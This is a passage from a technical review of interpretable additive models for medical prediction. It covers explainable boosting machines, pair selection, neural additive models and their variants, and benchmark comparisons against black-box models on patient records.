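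A greedy program doesn't cycle through the features. It always fits the next tree to whichever feature reduces the error most. If feature B is a slightly noisier copy of feature A, the program keeps choosing A, and B's curve stays flat. Chang and colleagues built a greedy version of the EBM to study this tendency, and later compared its curves with the ordinary EBM's on real data.

The pneumonia data contain two tests of kidney function, blood urea nitrogen (BUN) and creatinine. A model fitted by cycling might give each a moderately steep curve. A model fitted greedily might have a steep curve for BUN and a flat one for creatinine, yet predict almost the same risks. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from the flat curve that creatinine does not matter. In the cycled model, the BUN curve would show only part of the risk from failing kidneys, because the creatinine curve would also show some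 of it.

Many descriptions of how the EBM is fitted are out of date. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page lists a change to the defaults in version 0.5.1, released on 8 February 2024. The program now mixes greedy steps with cyclic ones, at a default ratio of ten to one, and begins with heavily restrained rounds that set the basic shape of each curve. According to the documentation, this can improve accuracy but may change the curves. Setting the greedy ratio to 0 roughly restores the old behaviour. Two medical papers that both report "an EBM with default settings" may therefore have used different algorithms, and readers need the version number to tell.

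### Error bars from refitting

The EBM computes error bars by bagging. It fits the whole model several times on different random selections of the patients, plots the average curve, and uses error bars to show how much the individual curves vary around it. Caruana and colleagues used this procedure for the pneumonia curves. They drew the standard deviation rather than the much narrower standard error of the average curve because bagging tends to understate the variance of complex models and they preferred to be cautious.

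The current default is 14 refits, each of which holds out a different 15% of the patients. Any two refits therefore share most of their data, so their curves look more alike than curves fitted to two separate groups of patients would. For a plain average, the standard deviation across random 85% subsets is √(0.15/0.85), or about 0.42, times the true standard error. The factor will differ for boosted curves, but the default bars are still not 95% confidence intervals.

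Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, call the bootstrap intervals "only heuristically justified" as well as slow. Spline GAMs fitted by backfitting have had a proper theory of confidence intervals for decades, and Fang and colleagues derive one for boosted trees. Their method changes one line of the algorithm. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree t to the curve f. Theirs keeps a running average of the trees, multiplied by the learning rate λ:

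f_new = ((b − 1)/b) · f_old + (λ/b) · t

where b is the number of the round. Unlike a sum, the average settles down however long the program runs, and the limit is simple enough to analyse. Each curve's error is approximately normal in large samples, which gives a confidence interval from a single fit. Because the calculation works on bins, the time it takes does not grow with the number of patients.

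The averaging also shrinks the curves. Each tree estimates the remaining error, s − f, where s is the true effect and f is the fitted curve. The average stops changing when f = λ(s − f), which gives f = λs/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the curve has half the height of the true effect, so the program multiplies it by (1 + λ)/λ at the end.

The proofs assume a numerical outcome, truly additive effects, and curves without jumps, so they do not cover a yes-or-no outcome such as death or a jump like the one at a PF ratio of 332. Neither kind of error bar accounts for the choice of algorithm, so greedy and cyclic fits can produce different curves, each with narrow error bars.

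### Finding pairs with FAST

The hard part of building a GA2M is choosing which pairs of features to include, since even the pneumonia data have 1,035 possible pairs. Ideally, one would add the best pair, refit the whole model, and search again, but this takes too long on large datasets. Lou and colleagues instead fit the single-feature curves first, freeze them, and then look for pairs that explain the residuals, the errors left by those curves.

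Their ranking method, called FAST, gives each pair a crude test:

1. Cut each of the two features once, which divides the patients into four quadrants.
2. Predict the average residual within each quadrant.
3. Measure how much squared error this removes. If quadrant r contains nᵣ patients whose residuals sum to Sᵣ, the reduction is Σ Sᵣ²/nᵣ.
4. Repeat for every combination of cuts, and score the pair by its best result.

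The earlier black box adds 2 for patients who are both old and feverish and nothing for anyone else. If 400 patients divide equally among the four combinations and the outcome is that added amount, the best additive fit predicts −0.5 for patients with neither feature, 0.5 for those with one, and 1.5 for those with both. The residuals are +0.5 for patients with neither or both, and −0.5 for those with just one. Cutting on age or fever alone removes no error, because the residuals on each side average zero. Cutting on both produces four groups whose residuals sum to +50, −50, −50 and +50, which reduces the squared error by 4 × 2,500/100 = 100, or all of it. An ordinary decision tree picks one cut at a time, so it would have no basis for making the first one.

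FAST is quick because it reads the patients' records only once per pair of variables. It counts the patients and sums their residuals in each cell of a small grid, which was 8 by 8 in the experiments. For any combination of cuts, running totals over the grid give the totals for one quadrant, and subtraction from the row and column totals gives the other three.

The program then boosts the best-ranked pairs on the residuals, using slightly larger trees with three cuts. Caruana (2020), in lecture slides on the EBM, leaves the user to choose how many pairs to keep. For pneumonia, adding 10 pairs, a number chosen by cross-validation, raised the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.858.

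### How far to trust the chosen pairs

In a simulation with 10,000 records and 11 true interactions, FAST ranked ten of them highest but placed the weakest below a pair of variables that did not interact. It took about 10 seconds. Grove found all 11 but took almost a week.

FAST did less well in harder simulations. With 100 features, and therefore 4,950 pairs, it needed around a million records to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. Those simulations contained 1,000 interactions, probably many more than most clinical problems have. But the pneumonia model had only 9,847 training patients for its 1,035 pairs, so its ten pairs are better understood as useful for prediction than as the ten interactions that matter in pneumonia.

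Correlated features can make false interactions appear real. If x₁ truly interacts with x₂, and x₆ closely follows x₁, then x₆ and x₂ will seem to interact too. Lou and colleagues tested this with a correlation of 0.95. FAST could select the false pair, but its weight shrank quickly during boosting as the true pair replaced it. This correction works only if the true pair is also among the selected pairs. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) presents GAMI-Tree, a rival program that selects pairs with a different filter and fits them with more flexible trees. The paper reports that GAMI-Tree identifies interactions more accurately than the EBM, with similar or better predictions.

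A heat map shows a pair term, with one feature on each axis and colour for the contribution. The same feature can appear in several maps. In the pneumonia model, BUN has its own curve and appears in maps with respiration rate, glucose and sodium. A doctor has to check at least four plots to find what one patient's BUN adds, and the way its effect is divided between the curve and the maps is partly a convention.

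The EBM's current defaults make this much worse. For classification, the program adds three pairs per feature, so the pneumonia data would produce 138 heat maps on top of 46 curves. According to InterpretML, too many pairs make a model harder to interpret. Its recommended remedy is to include more pairs than wanted and then drop the least important. Several research groups proposed other remedies in 2026.

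### Letting a black box choose the pairs

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, replace FAST with a search that uses TabPFN, a large neural network. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model trained in advance on synthetic tables, and it can make predictions for a new table without further training. For each record, the method hides various combinations of features from TabPFN and measures how the prediction changes. It then lists the groups of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The groups listed for the most records become terms in an EBM.

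The final model contains no part of TabPFN, so its plots still show the whole computation. On 79 datasets, the researchers ranked nine ways of choosing one to eight interactions. Their method had an average rank of 3.5 on regression problems and 3.1 on classification problems, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. Its selections were also more stable, with 82% of the chosen interactions staying the same when the search used 200 samples instead of 500, compared with 55% for FAST.

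Average ranks do not show how much accuracy improved, and the advantage shrank as the number of interactions grew. The search also takes far more computing than FAST and can return groups of three features, which a single heat map cannot display. The biggest gap in the evidence is that every dataset had fewer than 2,000 records and fewer than 10 features, which allows at most 36 pairs. FAST works less well with thousands of pairs, and these experiments do not show whether TabPFN would do better.

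### Making every pair term a simple hill

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects to the shapes of EBM heat maps more than to their number, because they often have ragged contours that nobody can compare with medical knowledge. In a bivariate additive model (BAM), each term is a single hill or valley over two features, based on the Gaussian bell curve. Eight numbers describe it: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle, and four widths, which let it fall away faster on one side than on the other. During training, each axis starts as a blend of all the features and gradually narrows to one.

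The restriction reduces accuracy surprisingly little when interactions are strong. In predicting hourly bicycle rentals, a BAM with 15 terms had a typical error of 66, compared with 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for an EBM with them. The BAM did less well on the only health dataset, a survey of 70,692 people with diabetes as the outcome. Its AUROC was 0.824, compared with 0.825 for logistic regression, 0.829 for the EBM without pairs and 0.831 for the EBM with them. A hospital with data like these could use logistic regression and get a simpler model with no loss in AUROC.

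Training is also sensitive to its random starting point, so Koike runs it ten times and keeps the model that fits the training data best. A hill in the fitted curve looks tidy because the formula allows nothing else. A narrow dip like the one at 332 would need its own term, and with only 15 terms available, the program might well smooth over it, which is a serious drawback for anyone looking for faults in the data.

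### One curve per region

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) removes the heat maps. Its models, called CALMs, can give a feature several curves, and a simple condition decides which one applies. In the bicycle data, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another for days off. In the pneumonia data, age could have one curve for patients with cancer and one for everyone else.

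To find the conditions, the program first trains a black-box model, by default the boosted-tree program XGBoost. It measures how much each feature's effect on the model's predictions varies from record to record. For the features whose effects vary most, it searches for thresholds on other features that split the records into groups with more uniform effects. It keeps the splits that help most in reproducing the black box's predictions, then fits the curves to the actual outcomes by boosting. By default, a feature can have at most four curves.

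On 24 datasets, CALMs never did worse than a GAM by more than the variation between test folds. They added about eight curves, while an EBM with pairs added 14 or 15 heat maps. But that EBM was more accurate than CALMs on 8 of the 14 regression datasets and 3 of the 10 classification datasets, and less accurate on only one. CALMs took a median of 21 seconds to fit, against 4 for an EBM. In a small study, 25 people answered 54% of questions about the bicycle model correctly from the curves and 34% from the heat maps. All of them saw the two in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference.

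The conditions also create jumps that a reader can miss. In the bicycle model, the temperature curve switches to a different one between 6 and 7 a.m., so moving the hour from 6 to 7 changes the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve shows. The plots mark such places with a dotted line and an arrow for the direction, but the exact change depends on the other features. In a hospital, a split at age 65 could give two patients a year apart in age noticeably different risks because of a threshold that the program chose. The splits are fairly stable. Across five refits, the full set of conditions stayed the same for 71% of features.

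## Fitting the curves with neural networks

A neural additive model (NAM) fits each curve with a small neural network, whereas an EBM uses boosted trees. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) found NAMs about as accurate as EBMs and recommended NAMs mainly because neural networks are easier to adapt to new tasks and to build into larger models.

### One network per feature

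In a NAM, the network for age takes a patient's age and outputs one number, the height of the age curve at that point. Every other feature has its own network, and the networks are not connected. The model adds up their outputs, as any GAM does. The age curve can be drawn by running the age network on every age and plotting the results. The plot shows exactly what age contributes to the model's sum, because the age network has no other input.

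Backpropagation trains all the networks together, whereas backfitting would change one curve at a time. It calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If a patient dies after the model predicted a 10% risk, the error is the same for every feature's network, so training tends to raise all the curves at that patient's values. If the patient's BUN and creatinine are both high, both curves rise, and how they divide the effect depends partly on the networks' random starting weights.

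The idea dates from 1999, when William Potts proposed generalized additive neural networks. His networks had one to five hidden units per feature, and a person had to inspect plots to decide when to add another. Agarwal and colleagues automated the fitting and tested two much larger designs. One has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, with about 6,400 parameters per feature. The other has a single layer of 1,024 units of a new type called ExU.

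### Why ordinary networks smooth over jumps

The units in the first design are ReLUs, the most common type. A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU adds one bend to the curve, so the curve is made of straight pieces. With enough pieces it can approximate any shape, but training may not find the right ones.

Agarwal and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show that ReLU networks can struggle to fit jagged curves. They took 100 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 yes-or-no outcomes at each value. Neighbouring probabilities are unrelated, so a curve that fits the data must jump at almost every point. A network with 1,024 ReLUs still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data, and so did one with three hidden layers.

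Some of these jumps go from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, a rise of 4.4 in log odds, over a distance of 0.02, which is a slope of more than 200. Training starts from small weights and would have to build up that slope gradually, along with an equal and opposite slope just after the jump. If the two slopes differed in size by only 1%, the whole curve to the right would tilt by about 2 for each unit of x. A smooth curve through the middle is much easier to reach. The failure disappeared when the researchers computed each step from the whole dataset instead of a small batch, which confirms that the obstacle was training and not capacity.

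A spline also smooths over jumps, but through an explicit penalty that an analyst can reduce. A ReLU network's formula does not specify how smooth its curves will be.

### The ExU unit

ExU stands for "exp-centered". The unit computes

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

where w and b are learned and f is an activation function such as the ReLU. The slope is e^w, so a small change in w makes a large difference: the slope is 20 at w = 3 and 55 at w = 4. Agarwal and colleagues draw the starting values of w from a normal distribution with a mean between 3 and 4 and a spread of 0.5. The untrained curve is therefore already jagged, which they found crucial for fitting jumps.

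The ReLU is also capped, usually at 1. The unit then outputs 0 up to x = b, rises to 1 over a distance of e^−w, and stays there. At w = 4 that distance is 0.018, slightly less than the gap between neighbouring points in the artificial data. Such a unit is almost a step function, much like a tree with one split in an EBM. A network of these units fitted the artificial data far better than the ReLU networks did.

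Being able to fit random noise is not useful in itself, and real curves usually have only a few jumps. Tuning selected ExU units for two of the paper's five real datasets: credit-card fraud and MIMIC-II, the intensive-care data in which risk drops at a PF ratio of 332. On MIMIC-II, the ExU curves were jumpier than the ReLU curves but predicted about equally well, so there was no reason to prefer either set on accuracy.

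### A disputed proof

Kim, Choi and Kim (2022) argue in *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* that ExU units often fail to learn. They reason that e^w is always positive, so x · e^w is negative whenever x is negative. The ReLU then outputs zero and has zero gradient, so training cannot adjust the unit. This would be a serious fault, because software commonly rescales features to centre on zero, which makes many patients' values negative.

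But the proof leaves out the shift b, so the theorem applies only to a unit with b fixed at zero. A real ExU unit is active whenever x is greater than b. If b is −0.5, an input of −0.3 becomes 0.2 · e^w, which is positive, and the unit can learn from it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently negative b would let the gradient through, and since b is learned, it can take such a value.

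Under this formula, a capped unit's output changes only over the short interval where it rises, so only patients whose feature values fall in that interval can change w or b. If there are none, the unit stays where it started. A network therefore needs many units whose starting positions cover the whole range of the feature, including negative values.

Kim and colleagues propose replacing ExU with ExpDive, which uses e^w − e^−w instead of e^w. This factor can be negative, so a unit can respond to values on either side of b. In their artificial test, the ExU network fitted poorly for negative inputs and the ExpDive network produced the sharpest curve. This supports their practical complaint about ExU, at least for the settings they used, even though the proof fails. The difference nearly vanished on real classification data, with an AUROC of 0.776 for ExU and 0.780 for ExpDive on the credit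 data from FICO's contest, and 0.823 for both on MIMIC-IV.

### Restraining the curves

With steep units and thousands of weights per feature, a NAM can easily fit noise. Agarwal and colleagues restrain it in four ways:

- Dropout switches off random hidden units during training. Each thinned-out network may have a jagged curve, but the full network behaves like their average, which is smoother.
- Weight decay penalizes large weights.
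- The output penalty adds the average squared height of the curves to the error, so a curve stays near zero unless the data justify moving it.
- Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks at random. If the BUN network is off for some steps, the creatinine network has to account for failing kidneys on its own, so the two end up sharing the effect.

When two features are correlated, feature dropout affects how much of their effect a reader sees in each one, but tuning set the dropout rate to zero on four of the five datasets, including MIMIC-II. The tuning optimized only accuracy, which hardly depends on how the effect is split between the features.

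To show uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues train many NAMs, up to 100 for some plots, and draw each model's curve as a thin, semi-transparent blue line. The lines merge into a dark band where the models agree, so a reader can see whether a bump appears in most of the models or only a few. An average curve with error bars would hide this. Like the EBM's error bars, the spread of the lines is not a confidence interval. Pink bars behind the lines are darker where there are more patients.

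### Several outcomes at once

A hospital might want to predict both death and kidney failure from the same records. Agarwal and colleagues handle such problems with a multitask NAM, which has several small networks for each feature. For each feature, every outcome has its own weighted sum of those networks' outputs. Each sum depends on only one feature, so every outcome still has an ordinary curve for age, which a reader can interpret without examining the networks. Boosted trees would need changes to how each tree chooses its cuts to handle several outcomes this way.

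Sharing networks helps when outcomes are related and data are scarce. In a simulation with six related outcomes and 2,500 training records, the average squared error was 0.712 for multitask NAMs and 1.083 for separate ones. Random noise accounted for about 0.69 of each error, so the multitask models came close to the best possible result. They did better than the separate models in 119 of 120 comparisons.

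Multitask training brought a negligible gain on real data. When Agarwal and colleagues treated men and women in the COMPAS records as two tasks, the overall AUROC rose from 0.737 to 0.739. But the curves showed that the seriousness of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women as for men, a difference that a single-task NAM would have hidden by averaging the two groups.

### A NAM inside a larger model

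A NAM's outputs can also serve as the parameters of another model. Agarwal and colleagues did this with the records of more than 3,000 COVID-19 patients. Their NAM estimates the benefit of each treatment from facts about a patient. An outer model then predicts the patient's risk of death from these estimates and the treatments the patient received. For example, if the NAM's output for steroids is a reduction of 0.4 in log odds, the outer model lowers the predicted log odds of death by 0.4 for a patient who received steroids.

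Nobody can observe a treatment's benefit for one patient, so there are no correct answers to train the NAM on directly. Instead, backpropagation passes the error in predicted deaths back through the outer model to the curves. Gradient descent can also fit the coefficients of a spline, so the paper overstates its case when it calls NAMs the only nonlinear GAMs suited to this because they are differentiable. Ordinary boosted trees, however, cannot be trained this way.

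The ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell, rises with inflammation. In the fitted curves, the estimated benefits of anticoagulants and of anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen fall as this ratio rises, while the estimated benefit of steroids increases slightly. Agarwal and colleagues find this medically plausible.

However, these curves come from observational data in which doctors chose who received each treatment, so they do not show the drugs' effects. If doctors gave anticoagulants to highly inflamed patients mainly when they suspected a dangerous clot, those patients would have died more often, and the curve would show a falling benefit even if the drug had helped all of them. According to the paper's appendix, NAMs, like all GAMs, are not causal and cannot predict the effect of an intervention. This limitation applies to the "treatment benefits" in the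 paper's example.

### Fixing particular weaknesses

Most later versions of the NAM address one weakness each. NODE-GAM (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2022) handles jumps in the curves with trees that backpropagation can train. A patient whose value is close to a cut goes partly down both branches, so the error changes gradually as the cut moves, and training can find a good position for it.

Neural basis models, also from 2022, need fewer weights than NAMs, which use a separate network for each feature. A neural basis model uses a single network to produce a set of basic shapes, and each feature's curve is a weighted sum of them. With 100 shapes, an extra feature adds only 100 weights instead of thousands.

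These changes have made little difference to accuracy on patient records. In the benchmark in *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026), NAMs, NODE-GAMs and neural basis models had AUROCs within 0.01 of each other on both MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III.

Bayesian NAMs estimate a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set, which gives each curve an uncertainty band without training a large ensemble.

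Sparse NAMs reduce the number of curves by treating all the weights in a feature's network as one group and penalizing the group's overall magnitude. Training can then set the entire network to zero, which removes the feature. But a sparse model without interactions can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another.

*Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (Hung, Lin and Calhoun, 2025) presents a method meant to find interacting features in datasets with few records and many features. One example is a brain study with about 500 observations of 11,000 features, which form about 60 million pairs. The method first fits a sparse additive model to screen for features with a "footprint", the trace that an interaction leaves on a single feature. Suppose risk rises by 2 for patients who are both old and feverish, and half of each age group has a fever. The average rise is 1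 among old patients and 0 among young ones, so age has a footprint. If 50 features pass this screen, only 1,225 pairs remain to be tested.

An interaction can also leave no trace in a feature's average effect. If risk rises by 2 for patients who are either old or feverish but not both, the average rise is 1 in both age groups, and the screen drops age. Hung and colleagues prove that this happens only when the effects balance exactly, which they consider rare. With 500 records, however, a trace that exists may be too weak to detect. The main version of their model also puts all the interacting features into one shared network, which can't be plotted if there are more than two. A second version models the features in pairs.

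### Adjustable additivity

A neural additive expert model gives each feature several networks, called experts, and so several possible curves. A gate sets the weight of each expert for the patient at hand, using all of the patient's features. The contribution of feature i is

oᵢ = r₁g₁(xᵢ) + r₂g₂(xᵢ) + ... + r_K g_K(xᵢ)

where the g's are the experts' outputs and the r's are the weights, which add up to 1. Suppose that at age 80 one expert outputs 1.0 and another 0.2. A patient with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gets a contribution of 0.8 for age. Another 80-year-old with the weights reversed gets 0.4.

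During training, a penalty λ pushes the experts for each feature towards the same curve. If λ is very large, their curves are identical, so the gate makes no difference and the model is a GAM. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that comes from the feature's own value, averaged over features. The table shows their results for predicting Californian house prices.

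| Penalty λ | Additivity | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

Raising λ to 1 barely reduced accuracy, but making the model fully additive increased the error by 29%. The right setting will differ between datasets, and house prices depend strongly on combinations of latitude and longitude.

The plot for a feature shows the highest and lowest expert output at each value. The contribution always lies between these bounds, even for a patient unlike any in the training data. Xiong and colleagues are too generous in counting one plot per feature as a full explanation and presenting this as simpler than a GA2M with its many heat maps. A reader can calculate a GA2M's prediction from its plots, whereas the band for age 80 shows only that the contribution is between 0.2 and 1.0. To find the exact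 value, the reader needs the gate, which has a separate set of weights for every ordered pair of features. At λ = 0.1, the default, nearly half of the variation in an average feature's contribution to house prices came from the other features.

### Predicting when an event will happen

Survival models predict when an event such as death will happen, and they have to allow for patients who leave a study before the event. Many estimate the hazard, the rate at which the event happens at time t among patients who have not yet had it. In ADHAM (Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025), a feature is still a single measurement, such as heart rate, but its network also takes time as an input. The result is a surface over heart rate and time, which can be drawn as a set of survival curves, one for each heart rate.

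The patient's hazard is a weighted average of these single-feature hazards:

hazard(t) = w₁h₁(t, x₁) + w₂h₂(t, x₂) + ... + wₚhₚ(t, xₚ)

The weights add up to 1 and depend on all the patient's features, because ADHAM assigns each patient partly to several subgroups with different weights. The plots alone therefore do not give a patient's risk. Risk factors add to each other in a GAM, but averaging prevents this in ADHAM. If a patient's age alone implies a hazard of 2% a day, their temperature alone implies 3%, and there are no other features, ADHAM's estimate must lie between 2% and 3%.

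Ketenci and colleagues train each single-feature hazard separately so that correlated features cannot distort one another's curves. This makes the curves stable, but the age curve then includes the added risk from illnesses that become more common with age. Backfitting and joint training are meant to remove that risk from the age curve.

ADHAM had mixed results on SUPPORT, a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients. Ketenci and colleagues measured ranking with the C-index, a counterpart of AUROC for survival times. At the earliest of three time points, the C-index was 0.660 for ADHAM, 0.621 for an earlier survival NAM called TimeNAM, and 0.663 for the best black box. At the latest time point, ADHAM's probabilities were worse than TimeNAM's, with an average squared error of 0.247 compared with 0.230. Giving everyone a 50% risk would score about 0.25. On records of kidney patients, ADHAM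 and TimeNAM ranked patients about equally well, and both did worse than the best black box.

### Half a minute of breathing as a feature

*Neonatal apnea and hypopnea prediction in infants with Robin sequence* (Vetter, Lim and colleagues, 2024) uses 30-second recordings of individual signals as features. Infants with Robin sequence have a narrow upper airway, and their breathing often stops or becomes shallow. The researchers recorded 19 of them overnight in Tübingen, Germany, and used six signals, including nasal air pressure, chest and abdominal movement, heart rate and blood oxygen. The model has to distinguish recordings that end 15 seconds before such an event from recordings at least three minutes away from one.

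Each signal has its own convolutional network, which detects short patterns anywhere in the recording, and the model adds the six outputs. Vetter and colleagues tested it on each infant after training it on the other 18. The average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.778 for logistic regression on 24 hand-designed summaries of the signals. A black-box network that could combine the signals freely did no better than the NAM. In the median infant, the model identified 70% of the recordings that preceded an event when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 20% of the control recordings.

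Continuous monitoring would be harder, because the researchers removed periods when the infant was moving and put most moments within three minutes of an event in neither group. They also had no infants from another hospital, and the predictions for one of the 19 infants were not significantly better than chance.

The breathing signals have five values per second, so each network takes 150 numbers as input and its curve can no longer be plotted. A nurse could still see how much each signal contributed to a prediction. Nasal pressure contributed most overall, and a model with only three of the signals scored as well as the full one. An activation map also colours each moment of a signal by how strongly it counted for or against an upcoming event, and the average of the map gives the signal's contribution. The map shows which parts of the recording influenced the prediction, but the nurse has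 to guess what pattern the network found there. Unlike a curve, the map doesn't show how the network would respond to a different recording.

### Nine curves for heart transplants

*Predicting heart transplant outcomes using explainable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the original NAM. Its model predicts death within a year of a heart transplant from nine features: the ages of recipient and donor, the donor's creatinine, the time the heart spent without a blood supply, and five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the recipient was on a ventilator. Each feature has its own small network, and the paper plots all nine curves. Predicted risk is highest for the youngest and oldest recipients and rises steeply once the heart has spent more than 210 minutes without a blood supply.

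The researchers trained the model on 45,927 US transplants from 1994 to 2013. On 15,200 transplants from 2019 to 2024, its AUROC was 0.827, compared with 0.773 for an earlier neural network and 0.643 for a conventional score.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the paper's results. The text reports higher AUROCs than a table does, with 0.789 against 0.770 for transplants in central and western Europe and 0.776 against 0.750 for those in Scandinavia. A fourth group, from the researchers' own hospital in China, has only 14 patients, too few to support any conclusion. Zhou and colleagues also added artificial deaths to the training data to balance it, which normally makes predicted risks much too high, yet they report nearly perfect calibration. One figure shows the effect of the recipient's age varying with the diagnosis. A model that only adds one curve per feature cannot represent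 that pattern, so it must come from a separate analysis.

### Passages of text as features

*Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) applies the additive form to clinical notes. Its method, CALM, is unrelated to the tree-based CALMs that switch between curves. Each feature is a passage of text, either a section of a note, such as "Present illness", or a question with its answer, such as the patient's mental status on arrival. The same language model processes each passage separately, and a small output layer for that section or question turns the result into a score. CALM averages the scores and adds a constant.

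K and colleagues predicted deaths from the admission notes of intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, and their additive models were slightly but fairly consistently less accurate than ordinary ones. With the largest language model they tried, the AUROC was 0.862 for the additive version and 0.874 for an ordinary one that processed the whole note at once. With the notes converted into 50 questions and answers, the figures were 0.842 and 0.857. On a third task, predicting deaths after discharge, the additive version did slightly better with some language models and worse with others. Training the additive model to imitate the ordinary one's predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. The researchers trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, but only about 10% of the test patients died, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the probabilities before using them.

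K and colleagues can draw something like a curve only for some passages. Many patients share short answers such as "Unresponsive" or "Awake and alert", so the score for each common answer can be plotted. The description of the present illness is different for every patient, so there is no scale of possible descriptions to plot its score against, and the reader cannot see which words produced the score. The section on allergies was one of the two most influential in the admission notes, which is hard to explain medically without knowing what information the language model extracted from it.

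Even with short answers, the model gave different risks to patients whose breathing support was recorded as "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing. The answers also depend on a second black box, Google's Gemini, which extracted them from the original notes before the additive model processed them. If Gemini misreads a note, the plots will show exactly how the extracted answer affected the predicted risk, but not that the answer was wrong.

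## Accuracy on patient records compared with opaque models

The largest recent comparison of an additive model with black boxes covers nearly the whole adult population of Ontario, Canada. In *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, Habbous, Austin and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 12.1 million adults alive on 1 January 2022 would die within a year. About 1% died. On the 30% of people set aside for testing, the AUROC was 0.926 for logistic regression, 0.931 for the best EBM and 0.933 for the best black box, a boosted-tree model built with CatBoost.

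### Deaths in Ontario

These AUROCs are high partly because any model that uses age will rank most of the pairs correctly. Only 0.05% of people aged 18 to 24 died, compared with 26% of those aged 95 or over.

Habbous and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged people who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the PR-AUC is roughly the average precision across levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.01, the event rate here, so a PR-AUC of 0.28 is far better than chance.

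To measure calibration, they sorted people into 100 groups by predicted risk and averaged the gap between predicted and observed death rates. This average is a version of the integrated calibration index (ICI), shown here in percentage points.

| Model | AUROC | PR-AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.926 | 0.256 | 0.22 |
| EBM, 50 rounds, no pairs | 0.926 | 0.230 | 0.59 |
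| EBM, 50 rounds, 15 pairs | 0.926 | 0.249 | 0.21 |
| EBM, 1,000 rounds, 20 pairs | 0.931 | 0.268 | 0.08 |
| CatBoost | 0.933 | 0.281 | 0.03 |

The best EBM was closer to CatBoost than to logistic regression in AUROC and calibration, but only about halfway between them in PR-AUC. CatBoost's remaining advantage is therefore mostly among the people at highest risk.

The 50-round EBM without pairs had worse precision-recall and calibration than logistic regression, almost certainly because 50 rounds were too few. With a learning rate of 0.01, each tree corrects about 1% of the remaining error, so 50 rounds bring a curve only about 40% of the way to its final height. If all the curves are too flat by a similar factor, patients stay in nearly the same order of risk and the AUROC hardly changes, but high risks come out too low and low risks too high. A study that tried only this version would have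 found the EBM worse than logistic regression. The 1,000-round version took 62 minutes to fit, compared with 12 for CatBoost and one for logistic regression.

Habbous and colleagues tuned the models by hand because they lacked the computing power for a systematic search. Changing the settings affected PR-AUC as much as changing the model did. Three versions of CatBoost had PR-AUCs of 0.267, 0.276 and 0.281, and the best EBM had 0.268. More tuning might have closed the gap or widened it. Better data helped about as much as a better algorithm. Replacing hospital diagnosis codes with cancer types from a registry and kidney disease measured by blood tests, and recording where each diagnosis was made, raised CatBoost's PR-AUC from 0.281 to 0.290.

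The researchers then applied CatBoost, but not the EBM, to adults alive in January 2024. The AUROC was still 0.933, but the model now underestimated risk, and its calibration error grew to 0.08 points, the same as the EBM's on the original test set. Two years of change in the population had erased CatBoost's calibration advantage, though the EBM's calibration might have worsened just as much.

### Emergency admissions, tested on later patients

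In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026) used 387,407 emergency department visits at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data to predict whether staff would admit the patient. They trained the models on patients in the 2008–2016 groups and tested them on 77,481 visits by patients in the 2017–2019 group, with no patient in both. This is a harder test than a random split, which tests a model on patients from the same period as the training data.

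For predictions made two hours after arrival, before any laboratory results, an EBM with ten pairwise interactions had an AUROC of 0.817 and a PR-AUC of 0.760. Histogram boosting, a fast kind of boosted-tree model, had 0.821 and 0.766, while logistic regression had only 0.742 and 0.668. The gap between the EBM and histogram boosting is statistically significant, as even small gaps tend to be with this many visits.

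Logistic regression came within 0.007 of the best model in Ontario but trailed by 0.079 in the emergency data, probably because the inputs differ. Most of the Ontario features are yes-or-no facts, such as a diagnosis of dementia, and for those a single weight does as well as a curve. The emergency data contain more measurements whose effects don't follow a straight line. In the EBM's curves, both low and high pulse pressure raise the predicted chance of admission, and the number of medicines a patient takes at home matters a lot up to five and very little beyond 15. Hospitals may therefore gain a lot from a GAM if their data include vital signs and blood tests, but little if they have mostly coded diagnoses.

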